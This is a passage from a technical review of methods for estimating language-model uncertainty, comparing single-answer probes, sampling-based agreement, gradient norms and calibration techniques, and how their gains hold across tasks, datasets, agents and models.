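| Task | Gemma 7B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.866 / 0.882 | 0.811 / 0.897 | 0.861 / 0.874 |
| CoQA | 0.737 / 0.762 | 0.667 / 0.807 | 0.737 / 0.769 |
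| Translation | 0.829 / 0.855 | 0.724 / 0.779 | 0.724 / 0.745 |
| MMLU | 0.776 / 0.833 | 0.698 / 0.719 | 0.793 / 0.830 |

Adding activations helped in all 12 settings. The median gain was 0.029, and the two largest gains, both for Llama 2, raised the average to 0.044. Liu and colleagues graded TriviaQA and CoQA by word overlap, which penalizes long answers. When Santilli and colleagues changed the grader, trained probes were among the signals whose rank changed most, so some of the gain on these two datasets may come from activations that encode answer length. MMLU's multiple-choice questions don't have this problem, and the gains there were still 0.021 to 0.057.

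These results include no test of activations alone, so they don't show whether the hybrid beats a plain probe. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, tested a probe, features of the reasoning text, and the two combined on hard mathematics problems, using Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Eleven text features, such as how often the model checks its work or backtracks, gave an AUROC of 0.78 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger. The probe reached 0.81 for both. Adding the probe's score to the text features raised their AUROC by about 0.04, to roughly 0.82 and 0.81, which is at most 0.01 better than the probe alone.

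*Operational Proto-Introspection* reports a larger gain. On GSM8K, length and token probabilities gave an AUROC of 0.731, hidden states alone gave 0.745, and all three together gave 0.797. The paper reports two faults in this result. The text given to the probe sometimes ended where the reference number first appeared, so the amount of text depended on whether the answer was right. A limit of 224 tokens also cut many solutions short, and doubling it raised the share of correct answers from 61% to 94%. On a synthetic logic task without the first fault, hidden states added 0.095 on a fresh set of 599 questions. Once the baseline included proof depth and prompt length, the gain fell to 0.032, with an interval from −0.031 to 0.098. Much of the signal the probe used probably reflected the difficulty of the question.

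Signals from different places inside the network can also complement each other. *TriLens* (2026) uses three points in every layer: the output of the attention block, the output of the feed-forward block, and the running state that both blocks add to. It converts the activations at each point into a probability distribution over the vocabulary and computes its entropy. Adding either block's entropies to those of the running state improved the result in all 12 test settings, and using all three improved it further. Including a measure of disagreement between the two blocks as well improved the result by only 0.001 on average.

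### What they add once samples are available

In the most direct test, described earlier, Li and colleagues found that hidden states added almost nothing on recalling identifiers and 0.03 to 0.06 on multiple-choice questions. *Operational Proto-Introspection* found no measurable gain from adding a probe to a baseline that included the agreement among finished samples. That probe read only the first 48 tokens of the reasoning, so the result is weak evidence about a probe that reads the whole answer.

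A signal from one answer is most likely to help where all samples agree on a mistake, because semantic entropy is zero there. In *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026), the share of wrong answers for which all samples had the same meaning ranged from 39% on AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous questions, to 99% on financial summaries. Among questions with full agreement, the median uncertainty computed from token probabilities was higher for wrong answers than for right ones on six of seven datasets. But depending on the dataset, 21% to 56% of these wrong answers had uncertainty below the median for right answers. This share would be 50% if the signal were uninformative, so token probabilities were quite useful on some datasets and useless on at least one.

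Activations might also help catch repeated mistakes, but Subhnil and colleagues' results are not encouraging. They sampled continuations from many points in each wrong solution to see whether the model could still have reached the right answer. With a cutoff of 0.5, the larger model's probe accepted 47% of the wrong answers when success remained possible throughout the solution. On problems that the model could hardly ever solve, the probe accepted about 80% of the wrong answers. The probe was therefore better at catching errors that agreement between samples should also catch, because another sample would often have given a different answer. This pattern partly depends on how the probe is trained. A second probe on the same hidden states, with different labels and a different design, was better at catching solutions that a single step had made unrecoverable than those that stayed recoverable.

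### Can one answer replace ten samples?

The broadest comparison is the 2024 Apple study by Xiong and colleagues, which covered six datasets, six models and two ways of prompting. Sampling gained at most 0.02 in most settings. It had a clear advantage only on questions that test knowledge, while probes did well mainly on mathematics and truthfulness benchmarks. Correlations between methods were moderate, which is only weak evidence that the methods complement each other. The study also tested a simple combination of single-sample features, which matched or beat the best existing methods. Still, sampling may have gained more than 0.02 in up to a third of the settings, and a user's factual questions could easily fall in that third.

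*Uncertainty-Aware Fusion* (Dey, Merugu and Kaveri, 2025) reports a smaller test that fits the results on truthfulness. It compared semantic entropy with HaloScope, an internal-state signal that learns from ungraded answers, on TruthfulQA. HaloScope had the higher AUROC for five of six models, averaging 0.75 against 0.70, although Mistral 7B alone accounts for about half of the difference. Semantic entropy may have done worse because a model is likely to repeat a common misconception in every sample.

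Even the probability of one answer can compete with semantic entropy. *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs* (2024) argues for using only the log-probability of the greedy answer. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (2026) tested this signal on eight models that had to write calls to external tools. It measured the error remaining as a user rejects the least certain calls, scaled so that lower is better. The log-probability scored 0.36, 0.39 and 0.49 on three tasks, and the better of two versions of semantic entropy scored 0.40, 0.49 and 0.68. The standard errors are 0.10 to 0.21, so the sizes of these gaps are weak evidence, but the log-probability did better on all three tasks.

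Semantic entropy is a weak baseline, however, since plain sequence probability also beat it in all nine comparisons by Vashurin and colleagues. A hybrid that uses samples well is a fairer comparison. In the tests by Chauhan and colleagues, restricting the trained combiner to the token probabilities of one answer lowered AUROC by 0.09. The median gain from activations in the tests by Liu and colleagues was 0.03. This suggests that activations would recover about a third of the loss, though the estimate is rough because the models and tasks differ. Adding P(True) or a stated percentage would recover more, and each would need at most one short extra call.

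CoCoA Light is the best evidence that activations can replace samples, since it kept about five-sixths of the full method's gain. But its prediction can only be as good as the agreement score it estimates, so it is also likely to miss errors a model repeats across samples.

### Gradient norms and checks on the input

Activations are not the only extra information in a single answer. Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2026), in *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms*, measure how much the answer's average token probability would change if the model's weights changed slightly. If training has left the weights uncertain, an answer that is very sensitive to them is uncertain too. They assume that all weights are equally uncertain and that their errors are unrelated, which reduces the calculation to the squared length of the gradient. The second score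 is a likelihood signal. With T tokens of probability p_t and model weights θ, the two are

$$U_{\text{gradient}} = \left\lVert \nabla_\theta\, \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t \right\rVert^2, \qquad U_{\text{token}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t(1-p_t)$$

A logistic regression combines them. Averaged over four models, the AUROCs were:

| Score | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.55 | 0.52 |
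| Token score | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Both | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| P(True) | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.54 | 0.55 |

In experiments by Grünefeld and colleagues, adding the gradient norm to the token score gave a gain of 0.027 on TruthfulQA, with an interval from 0.002 to 0.054. The combination did worse there than the token score alone for both Llama models, but better than either score alone for OLMo 1B and Phi-4. On TriviaQA, the gain was not significant. Only the gradient norm fell to near chance on that dataset, although they write that the combined score did.

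P(True) and the gradient norm were only weakly correlated, at about −0.2, and did well on different datasets. Combining them would be an obvious next step, but Grünefeld and colleagues did not try it. If P(True) and their own combined score were independent within each class, the best mix of the two would reach about 0.72 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.69 for P(True) alone.

A second signal can also look for a different cause of failure. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Side Uncertainty Estimation*, study a model that infers people's intentions from images or video with accompanying text. One score estimates the probability a that the image and text don't belong together. The other estimates the probability e that the answer is wrong even though they do. It comes from a single answer: the method randomly mixes the hidden states of the last layers, measures the resulting uncertainty at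 each token, and feeds the sequence to a small network. The overall risk is

$$U = a + (1-a)\,e$$

If a is 0.9 and e is 0.1, the risk is 0.91, whereas an average would give 0.50. The formula makes sense when either failure alone would spoil the answer, but both scores must be calibrated probabilities. Gao and colleagues report that their method detected mismatched inputs, wrong answers and overall failures better than the other methods they tested. The result for overall failures is partly built into the test, because they count a case as a failure if it has either fault, and they create the mismatches by swapping texts. That result does not show that the formula would help with two signals that both predict ordinary factual errors.

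### Model calls against graded answers

Single-answer hybrids move most of the cost from each new answer to the training stage.

| Hybrid | Extra work per answer | Graded answers | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities and activations | A small classifier | Hundreds or more | Weights |
| The same features from a second model | One reading pass by that model | Hundreds or more | Text |
| Gradient norm and token score | One backward pass | Enough to fit two weights | Weights |
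| CoCoA Light | A small network | None | Weights |
| Stated confidence and agreement | One more answer | None | Text |
| CoCoA | Ten more answers | None | Token probabilities |
| Trained combiner of 19 signals | Ten more answers and self-assessment | 100 to 500 | Token probabilities |

The method in the second row can be used with closed models because it needs only the question and the finished answer. Liu and colleagues had another open-weight model read both, and took the activations and token probabilities from that model. This did better than using the answering model's own features in five of 12 settings, including all four with Llama 2. Reading an existing answer takes much less time than writing one, because the model processes all the tokens at once.

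The gradient method took 0.06 to 0.15 seconds per answer on one graphics processor, while semantic entropy with ten samples took 5 to 11 seconds. P(True) took 3 to 7 seconds, but the version tested first samples five other answers and shows them to the model. The plain version needs only one short call, so the gradient method's speed advantage over it would be much smaller.

Training a probe on 600 answers takes 600 calls to produce the answers and another 600 if a language model grades them. Sampling ten extra answers takes ten calls per question, so the probe requires fewer calls in total after 120 questions. If people grade the answers at a minute each, the grading takes ten hours. The user has to repeat this work after switching to a new model, because a probe's weights fit only the activations of the model it was trained on. For someone with a few hundred questions and no reliable automatic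 grader, stated confidence averaged over two samples is probably the better choice.

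## Turning the combined score into a probability

Most of the results so far concern ranking. Ranking is enough for a user who sends the least certain tenth of a model's answers to a reviewer, but anyone who acts on the score itself needs it to be a calibrated probability.

### Where a ranking is not enough

Suppose a review costs $1 and an undetected wrong answer costs $10. If an answer is correct with probability p, skipping the review has an expected cost of $10(1 − p), so reviewing is cheaper whenever p is below 0.90. This threshold depends only on the costs, but it works only if the score is calibrated. If answers that score 0.95 are right 80% of the time, the user skips the review and loses $2 per answer on average, instead of the $1 a review would have cost.

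Scores that are too low also lead users to discard good answers. With the CoCoA cutoff of 0.8 described earlier, Hobelsberger and colleagues kept 33% of the answers on BoolQ, and 91% of those were correct, compared with 79% of all the language model's answers. Under the normal-distribution model used earlier, a calibrated score with the same AUROC (0.687) would put a little over half of the answers above 0.8, and about 87% of those would be correct. The cutoff would therefore have discarded many answers that had at least an 80% chance of being right.

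Users shown a confidence figure usually can't correct for such errors. In the same study, the model's stated confidence averaged 98.8% on GSM8K, but its accuracy was 65.1%.

### Averages of calibrated forecasts

Calibrating each signal before averaging does not solve the problem. Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), in *Combining probability forecasts*, proved that a weighted average of two or more distinct calibrated forecasts is never calibrated, unless one forecast has all the weight. The reason takes only a little algebra. Let Y be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, let p₁ and p₂ be calibrated, and let q = wp₁ + (1 − w)p₂. Calibration implies that E[Yp₁] = E[p₁²], and likewise for p₂. Expanding the squares then gives

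$$\mathbb{E}\left[(Y-q)\,q\right] = w(1-w)\,\mathbb{E}\left[(p_1-p_2)^2\right]$$

If q were calibrated, the left side would be zero, but the right side is positive unless the two forecasts always agree. Since Y and q have the same mean, a positive value means that answers with a high q are right more often than q implies, and answers with a low q are right less often. The average therefore stays too close to the model's overall accuracy. This error grows with the disagreement between the forecasts, so the signals most worth combining can produce the worst-calibrated average.

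Ranjan and Gneiting correct the average by passing it through the cumulative distribution function of a beta distribution, an S-shaped curve with two adjustable parameters. With both parameters set to 3, it turns 0.70 into 0.84 and 0.30 into 0.16. In *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts*, Satopää and Ungar (2015) show that weighted averages of other kinds of forecasts have the same fault. They correct it by "extremizing", or moving the average away from the overall mean.

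### Adding up the evidence

The size of the correction depends on how much information the signals share. Suppose a model is right half the time, and two calibrated signals both give an answer a probability of 0.7. Each signal's odds are 0.7/0.3, or 2.33, so its reading is 2.33 times as likely for a correct answer as for a wrong one. If the signals are independent given whether the answer is correct, Bayes' rule multiplies these factors, giving combined odds of 5.44 and a probability of 0.845. Averaging the two probabilities gives only 0.70, because it ignores the extra evidence from the second signal.

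Multiplying odds is the same as adding their logarithms, the log-odds. When the signals are correlated, part of the second one repeats the first, and the sum is too large. For two equally strong signals under the normal model, with a within-class correlation of r, the correct rule is

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{1}{1+r}\left(\log\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} + \log\frac{p_2}{1-p_2}\right)$$

| Within-class correlation r | Average | Sum of log-odds | Correct probability |
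|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.845 | 0.845 |
| 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.845 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.845 | 0.76 |
| 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.845 | 0.72 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.845 | 0.70 |

The overshoot gets much worse with more signals. If ten signals each give a probability of 0.7 and every pair has a correlation of 0.5, adding their log-odds gives 0.9998, while the correct probability is 0.82.

Signals can overlap even when they come from separate observations. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) uses the example of a coin whose chance of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Two experts each see one flip come up heads, and each gives a probability of 2/3 that the next flip will be heads. The right combined forecast is 2/3 if they saw the same flip and 3/4 if they saw different flips. Adding the log-odds would give 4/5, which is too high even for separate flips because both depend on the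 coin's unknown bias. The difficulty of a question can link two uncertainty signals in the same way.

*Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) describes a rule that covers the cases in between. It averages the log-odds of k forecasts and multiplies the result by a factor a, so a = 1 gives the plain average and a = k gives the sum. In the example with two signals, the right factor is 2/(1 + r). The paper finds that the average should be extremized less when forecasters share more information, and that it is sometimes better to move it in the opposite direction.

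This rule ignores the model's overall accuracy, so it can move the average in the wrong direction. If the model is right 80% of the time, a calibrated signal of 0.7 lowers the probability that an answer is right. Two independent signals of 0.7 lower it further. The product of their odds, 5.44, divided by the model's overall odds of 4, gives odds of 1.36, or a probability of 0.58. Pushing their average away from 0.5 would instead give a probability above 0.7.

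### Fitting the score to the grades

Nobody knows the correlations in advance, so the tester estimates the correction from graded answers. Platt scaling does this with a logistic regression whose only input is the combined score. It has only a weight and an offset to fit, so one or two hundred graded answers can be enough if a few dozen of them are wrong. But it can't correct an error that doesn't follow an S-shaped curve.

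Binning makes no assumption about the shape of the curve. The tester groups the graded answers by score and gives each new answer the accuracy of its group. This takes more data, since 500 graded answers in ten equal bins leave only 50 per bin, and an accuracy of 80% in one bin then has a standard error of about 6 percentage points. Binning also gives every answer in a bin the same probability, and the bins' order by accuracy can differ from their order by score.

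Isotonic regression determines the groups from the graded answers. It sorts the answers by score and merges neighboring groups wherever the higher-scoring group has lower accuracy. The six toy answers from the first section, sorted from lowest score to highest, have the grades 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1. The third and fourth are in the wrong order, so isotonic regression merges them and returns 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1. The method can fit almost any rising curve, but with few answers it also fits noise. A common rule of thumb is to have about a thousand graded answers.

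Logistic regression on the log-odds of the individual signals combines them and calibrates the result in one step. Its weights account for the correlations between signals, and its intercept accounts for the overall accuracy. It needs enough answers to fit one weight per signal. The tester also has to cap the signals, for example at 0.99, before converting them, because a stated confidence of 100% has infinite log-odds.

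### Combine first, then calibrate on fresh answers

Averaging calibrated signals produces a score that is no longer calibrated, so calibration has to come after the signals are combined. With 1,000 graded answers, a tester might fit the combiner on 500, fit the calibration curve on another 200, and measure the result on the remaining 300.

Fitting the combiner and the calibration curve on the same answers makes the final probabilities too extreme. A combiner separates right from wrong answers better on the data it was fitted on than on new data, so a calibration curve fitted on that same data is too steep for new answers. Suppose the AUROC is 0.90 on the fitting answers and 0.80 on new ones. Under the normal model, with half the answers correct and the same spread on both sets, new answers that get a probability of 0.90 are right only 81% of the time. The AUROC on the test answers would not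 reveal the mistake, because a rising calibration curve does not change how the answers are ranked.

The toy example also shows why calibration should be tested on new answers. Isotonic regression lowers the ECE to zero and raises the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.94 on the six answers used to fit it, but these figures don't measure how well it works on other answers.

When graded answers are scarce, the tester can fit the calibration curve on out-of-fold scores, as in stacking. A logistic regression with a few weights, fit to several hundred answers, overfits so little that holding out data for a separate calibration step may not be worthwhile.

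### Does the improvement come from merging or from the grades?

Chauhan and colleagues report that trained combiners also improve calibration. Across 32 model-dataset pairs, including some with code and long answers, the best combiner had the lowest ECE in 29, and its ECE never exceeded 0.06. The table below summarizes their results.

| Score | Average ECE | Highest ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Best single scorer in each setting | 0.11 | 0.21 |
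| Constrained weighted average | 0.17 | 0.42 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Logistic regression | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| Random forest | 0.04 | 0.06 |

Values this low leave little room for improvement on the short answers. Each test part had 300 of them, and if they were split evenly into ten bins, the observed accuracy in a bin with a true accuracy of 80% would be off by about 0.06 on average by chance alone.

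Comparing the weighted average with logistic regression shows that merging signals does not by itself produce good calibration. Both methods merge the same signals and use the same grades, but the weighted average is fitted only to improve the ranking, not to produce realistic probabilities. On short answers, its AUROC was on average only 0.004 lower than that of logistic regression. However, logistic regression had the lower ECE in 31 of the 32 settings and tied in the other. For Gemini 2.5 Flash on SimpleQA, both had an AUROC of 0.83, but the ECE was 0.42 for the weighted average and 0.08 for logistic regression. On average, the weighted average's calibration was even worse than that of the best single scorer, although that scorer was picked using the test results.

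Chauhan and colleagues did not recalibrate the single scorers, so they compared scores fitted to the grades with raw scores. Much of a raw score's ECE can come from its typical level being too high or too low. One of their agreement scores uses BERTScore, which compares texts through word embeddings. Its ECE was 0.02 for Gemini Flash on BigMath, where the model got 94% of questions right, and 0.85 for GPT-4o-mini on SimpleQA, where the model got 8% right. A score that stayed near 0.95 for every answer would produce both results, and Platt scaling would easily correct its level.

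The same problem weakens the earlier evidence that CoCoA is better calibrated than sequence probability. In the tests by Hobelsberger and colleagues, sequence probability had an ECE of 0.203 on BoolQ. This equals the difference between the accuracy of 79.0% and the average confidence of 58.7%, so average confidence did not exceed accuracy in any bin, and raising the scores would have removed much of the error. On GSM8K, CoCoA had the lower ECE, but sequence probability ranked the answers better, so it would probably give more useful probabilities if both were recalibrated.

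The LM-Polygraph benchmark by Vashurin and colleagues tests recalibration on individual scores, including the hybrids semantic entropy and SAR. The researchers reserved 1,000 training examples per dataset for calibration and compared four ways to convert uncertainty into a confidence between 0 and 1. Linear scaling rescales the observed range to fit that interval, and quantile scaling uses the share of calibration answers that were more uncertain. Neither method uses the calibration answers' grades. Binning and a form of isotonic regression that avoids ties use those grades to estimate the expected quality of an answer.

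For almost all the scores, the two methods that use grades had a clearly lower mean squared error between confidence and answer quality. Isotonic regression, which Vashurin and colleagues recommend, also preserved the ranking, changing PRR by at most 0.001 for 22 of 23 scores. Binning had erratic effects on PRR, lowering it by 0.375 for the number of distinct meanings among the samples and raising it by 0.784 for P(True), which had often ranked answers no better than chance. Binning can reverse a signal that points the wrong way, but part of that increase may have come from the calibration set, which mixed tasks with very different average quality. A bin may therefore have partly identified the task an answer came from.

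A single signal can therefore gain much of the calibration benefit without a combiner. Merging signals can still improve the probabilities, but ECE is the wrong measure of that improvement because any perfectly calibrated score has an ECE of zero. The Brier score also depends on how well a score separates right from wrong answers, and lower is better. In tests on short answers by Chauhan and colleagues, the best single scorer had an average AUROC of 0.79, and the best trained combiner had 0.82. If both were perfectly calibrated and half the answers were correct, their Brier scores under the normal model would be about 0.19 and 0.17, compared with 0.25 for always predicting 0.5.

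## Whether the gains hold across tasks, datasets and models

Researchers have so far fitted and tested most trained combiners on the same dataset, with answers from the same model. This is easier than real use, where the questions soon differ from those with graded answers, and the user may start asking for code or switch to a new model.

### What a change can break

| Change | Example | What is most likely to break |
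|---|---|---|
| Another dataset of the same kind | One set of mathematics problems to another | Calibration, because the model's accuracy differs |
| Another kind of task | Trivia to mathematics | The strength of each signal |
| Another form of output | Short answers to programs | The scale of likelihood signals and the way of measuring agreement |
| Another model | GPT-4o to Gemini 2.5 Pro | The strength and scale of token probabilities |

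A change in a signal's scale affects the ranking of answers least. If every log-probability falls by the same amount, a weighted sum still ranks the answers in the same order, but its thresholds and probabilities become wrong. Doubling the spread of the log-probabilities can also change the order, because it gives them twice the influence the tester intended.

A change in strength is worse. Suppose likelihood has an AUROC of 0.85 on the graded task and agreement has 0.75, and the two are independent within each class. The best weights are then 61% and 39%. On a new task, likelihood falls to 0.55 and agreement stays at 0.75. The formula for two signals gives these AUROCs:

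| Score | Graded task | New task |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood alone | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| Agreement alone | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Weights fitted on the graded task | 0.89 | 0.68 |
| Equal weights | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| Weights fitted on the new task (16% and 84%) | 0.80 | 0.75 |

Compared with agreement alone, the weights that improved performance by 0.04 on the graded task reduced it by 0.07 on the new one. Equal weights do nearly as well on the graded task and reduce performance less on the new one.

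The correlation between signals can also change, which matters most for negative weights. In the earlier example, subtracting a useless signal raised another signal's AUROC from 0.80 to 0.85. If the correlation between the two disappears on new data, the same subtraction lowers the AUROC to 0.76.

### Another dataset of the same kind

Chauhan and colleagues used four pairs of datasets, one pair each for mathematics problems, factual questions, programming problems and long answers. They trained combiners on one dataset of each pair and tested them on the other, in both directions for every pair except programming, which they tested in only one. With four models, this gives 28 settings.

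The transferred combiner beat the best single scorer in 23 settings, tied in two and lost in three. Its AUROC was no lower than that of a combiner trained on the test dataset itself in 13 settings, and at most 0.03 lower in the others. In its three losses to the single scorer, it scored 0.85 against 0.86 on BigMath with Gemini Flash, 0.77 against 0.78 on SimpleQA with GPT-4o-mini, and 0.79 against 0.81 on code with Gemini Pro. In the first two, the combiner trained on the test dataset did not beat the single scorer either.

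As before, Chauhan and colleagues picked both winners by their test results. A user without grades for the new dataset couldn't do this and would have to carry over whatever did best on the old one. A single scorer chosen this way can do much worse than the best scorer on the new dataset. With Gemini Pro, CoCoA was the best scorer on BigMath, with an AUROC of 0.82, but had only 0.72 on OpenR1-Math, where the best scorer had 0.83. With GPT-4o-mini, semantic entropy was one of the two best scorers on OpenR1-Math but had only 0.74 on BigMath, where average token entropy had 0.85. Given the maximum loss of 0.03, the best transferred combiner had at least 0.86 in the first case and 0.84 in the second. So combining also protects against picking the wrong signal, and in these two cases that protection improves AUROC by more than the usual gain over the best signal.

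These results are all AUROCs, and calibration is more fragile. Gemini Flash answered 93% of the HotpotQA questions correctly but only 31% of those in SimpleQA. Suppose the signals have the same distribution on both datasets among right answers, and likewise among wrong ones. The ranking is then just as good on SimpleQA, but Bayes' rule requires dividing every answer's odds by

$$\frac{0.93/0.07}{0.31/0.69} \approx 30$$

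If a combiner trained on HotpotQA gave an answer a score of 0.95, that answer would be right only 39% of the time. *Shared Doubt* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a single probe moved between languages. How well the probe's calibration transferred depended on how close the model's accuracy was in the two languages. Under the assumption above, correcting the error requires only an estimate of the model's accuracy on the new dataset, and a hundred graded answers may be enough to make that estimate.

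### Another kind of task

Chauhan and colleagues did not test transfer between models or between domains, such as from mathematics to factual questions. They warn that the losses could be substantially larger in these cases.

In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) tested transfer between tasks for agents that write code to call tools. Their combiner is a logistic regression that uses up to 48 features, mostly statistics of the token probabilities within and across steps, to predict whether a run will succeed. On three datasets, it beat the best untrained score by 0.02 to 0.06 in AUROC when they trained and tested it on the same dataset. The next table compares this version with one trained on a different dataset.

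| Trained on | Tested on | AUROC, transferred | AUROC, trained on the test dataset | ECE, transferred | ECE, trained on the test dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | HotpotQA | 0.732 | 0.729 | 0.070 | 0.082 |
| SimpleQA | GPQA | 0.629 | 0.706 | 0.304 | 0.102 |
| MMLU-Pro | MATH500 | 0.792 | 0.816 | 0.081 | 0.048 |
| MMLU-Pro | StrategyQA | 0.689 | 0.665 | 0.028 | 0.055 |
| MMLU-Pro | HLE | 0.645 | 0.644 | 0.504 | 0.031 |

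The combiner lost its gain when transferred from simple factual questions to the graduate-level science questions of GPQA. It scored 0.629, below the 0.649 of the average token probability over the whole run, which needs no training. On HLE (Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions), the ranking held up but the calibration became much worse. The version trained on HLE had a Brier score of 0.09, which suggests that the agent got only about 10% of the questions right, so a combiner fitted on an easier dataset would be far too confident. The good result on StrategyQA is more surprising, since its subject matter differs from that of MMLU-Pro. Zhang and colleagues attribute the result to the short answers that both datasets require.

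### Thresholds set on other data

Bakman and colleagues tested whether a threshold chosen on one dataset still works on another. For each target from 0 to 100%, they found the threshold at which a signal flagged that share of the wrong answers in a calibration set of 500 answers. They applied the threshold to 1,000 other answers and measured the gap between the target and the share of wrong answers it caught. Averaged over all targets, the gaps for Llama 3 8B on TriviaQA were:

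| Signal | Threshold from TriviaQA | From Natural Questions | From GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length-normalized probability | 0.030 | 0.093 | 0.103 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.035 | 0.065 | 0.073 |
| Agreement (average similarity of the samples) | 0.041 | 0.033 | 0.169 |
| P(True) | 0.035 | 0.087 | 0.255 |
| Stated confidence | 0.172 | 0.182 | 0.280 |
| Probe on hidden activations | 0.046 | 0.029 | 0.142 |

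A gap of 0.255 means a threshold meant to catch 60% of the errors might catch 35% or 85%. If a quarter of the answers are wrong, chance alone produces a gap of about 0.03, so most signals did about as well as they could when the dataset stayed the same. Stated confidence did badly even on the same dataset, probably because it takes so few distinct values that no threshold comes close to most targets. The gaps are measured only on wrong answers, so a difference in the model's accuracy can't explain them. The signals took different values on errors in mathematics and errors in trivia.

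The gap stayed below 0.10 in every test for only four of the 19 signals. The largest gap, 0.395, came from LARS, a trained scorer that uses both the answer's text and its token probabilities. It occurred when a threshold from TriviaQA was applied to GPT-4o-mini's answers on GSM8K, even though LARS had been trained on both datasets.

Bakman and colleagues did not repeat the test for their combiners, but the effect on a simple hybrid, the sum of two signals, is easy to calculate. Suppose the signals are normally distributed with equal spread and are independent among wrong answers, and that thresholds on each signal and on the sum catch 80% of those answers. If wrong answers in new data look half a standard deviation more confident on one signal, that signal alone would catch 63% of them. The sum would catch 69% if only one signal shifts and 55% if both do. Adding signals dilutes a shift in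 one of them but makes a shared shift more harmful, because the shifts add up while the noise partly cancels. Shared shifts seem likely when all the signals respond to the difficulty of the question.

The wording of a prompt can also weaken some signals more than others. When Bakman and colleagues added an instruction to answer confidently and without hesitation, likelihood signals weakened most with GPT-4o-mini, and agreement scores weakened less. Typos and earlier conversation had little effect on most signals.

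### Code and long answers

For code, Chauhan and colleagues used 1,052 competitive programming problems and graded each program by running it on test cases. They kept stated confidence, P(True) and most of the token-probability scores. Because two correct programs can look quite different, they measured agreement by having a language model judge whether two programs would produce the same output for every valid input.

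For long answers, each model wrote a paragraph about each of 500 rivers and 84 edible mushrooms. Another language model split the paragraphs into claims, about 32 per paragraph, and checked the claims against Wikipedia. Six signals came from a graph that links each claim to the sampled paragraphs that support it. The simplest is the average support across the samples, and the other five measure how central the claim is in the graph. The combiner also used stated confidence and P(True) for each claim, but no likelihood signal.

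Each cell of the table gives the AUROC of the best single scorer and then of the best trained combiner.

| Output | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 0.87 / 0.89 | 0.84 / 0.85 | 0.86 / 0.88 | 0.86 / 0.88 |
| Claims about mushrooms | 0.70 / 0.72 | 0.66 / 0.67 | 0.72 / 0.74 | 0.71 / 0.72 |
| Claims about rivers | 0.67 / 0.70 | 0.67 / 0.69 | 0.67 / 0.71 | 0.66 / 0.69 |

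The combiner was ahead in all 12 settings, by about 0.02 on average, compared with 0.03 on short answers. On code, the choice of signal mattered more than combining. AUROCs were 0.82 to 0.87 for judged equivalence and 0.72 to 0.80 for the similarity of the programs' embeddings. For Gemini Pro, the entropy of the least certain token had an AUROC of 0.77, compared with 0.58 for the average token entropy, perhaps because one wrong token can break a program.

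Claims were much harder to score than short answers, and six of the eight signals were variations on agreement, so they had little room to complement each other. The 2,700 mushroom claims per model also came from only 84 paragraphs, and claims in the same paragraph are not independent, so they are weaker evidence than 2,700 independent claims would be. The method also takes a lot of computation. With ten samples, scoring one paragraph requires generating ten more paragraphs, making 21 calls to split and merge the claims, and running more than 300 checks of whether a sample supports a claim.

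Bakman and colleagues turned each claim into a question, had the model answer it, and applied the short-answer signals to that answer. Averaging the scores from five such questions usually helped, but PRR stayed well below its level on TriviaQA.

A long answer can also be a chain of reasoning with one final result. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Calibration in Large Language Model Long-Form Question Answering* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026) compared signals separately on 685,000 such responses to science and mathematics questions. Agreement was the best calibrated, and stated confidence correlated poorly with correctness. In the tests by Del and colleagues, stated confidence did better than agreement on science questions with two samples. The strength of stated confidence evidently depends on the model and the prompt, so weights fitted in one study could be wrong for the other.

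### Agents

For an agent, the tester also has to decide how to combine the scores from many steps into one score for the run. In *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, Bouchard and Chauhan (2026) compared token probabilities, agreement between repeated runs and self-assessment as separate signals, using five models and four sets of tool-use tasks. Agreement was often the strongest, but no kind of signal was reliable everywhere.

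Some token-probability scores seemed to change direction. With GPT-4o-mini, the average sequence probability over all turns had an AUROC of 0.64 on retail customer service and 0.38 on telecom support. A combiner fitted on the retail tasks would give this signal a positive weight, which would make its ranking of the telecom runs less accurate. For Qwen3.5-9B on telecom, the probability of the first turn had an AUROC of 0.23 and the average over turns had 0.73. The intervals are often ±0.10 or wider, so chance may explain part of these reversals.

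Uncertainty signals for agents should also be compared with a simple baseline, as answer length is used for text. In experiments by Lin and colleagues with four models and runs of up to 50 steps, stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the current step number. Some of the apparent skill of a hybrid that includes stated confidence could therefore come from how far the run has progressed. They also found that pooling all stages of the runs hid overconfidence that appeared only late, so a calibration curve fitted on pooled steps could be wrong late in long runs.

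### Another model

The results of Chauhan and colleagues show how much the value of token probabilities depends on the model. These are the AUROCs of the best token-probability scorer in each setting:

| Model | BigMath | OpenR1-Math | SimpleQA | HotpotQA | DROP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.744 | 0.697 | 0.611 | 0.769 | 0.686 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.722 | 0.617 | 0.542 | 0.736 | 0.687 |
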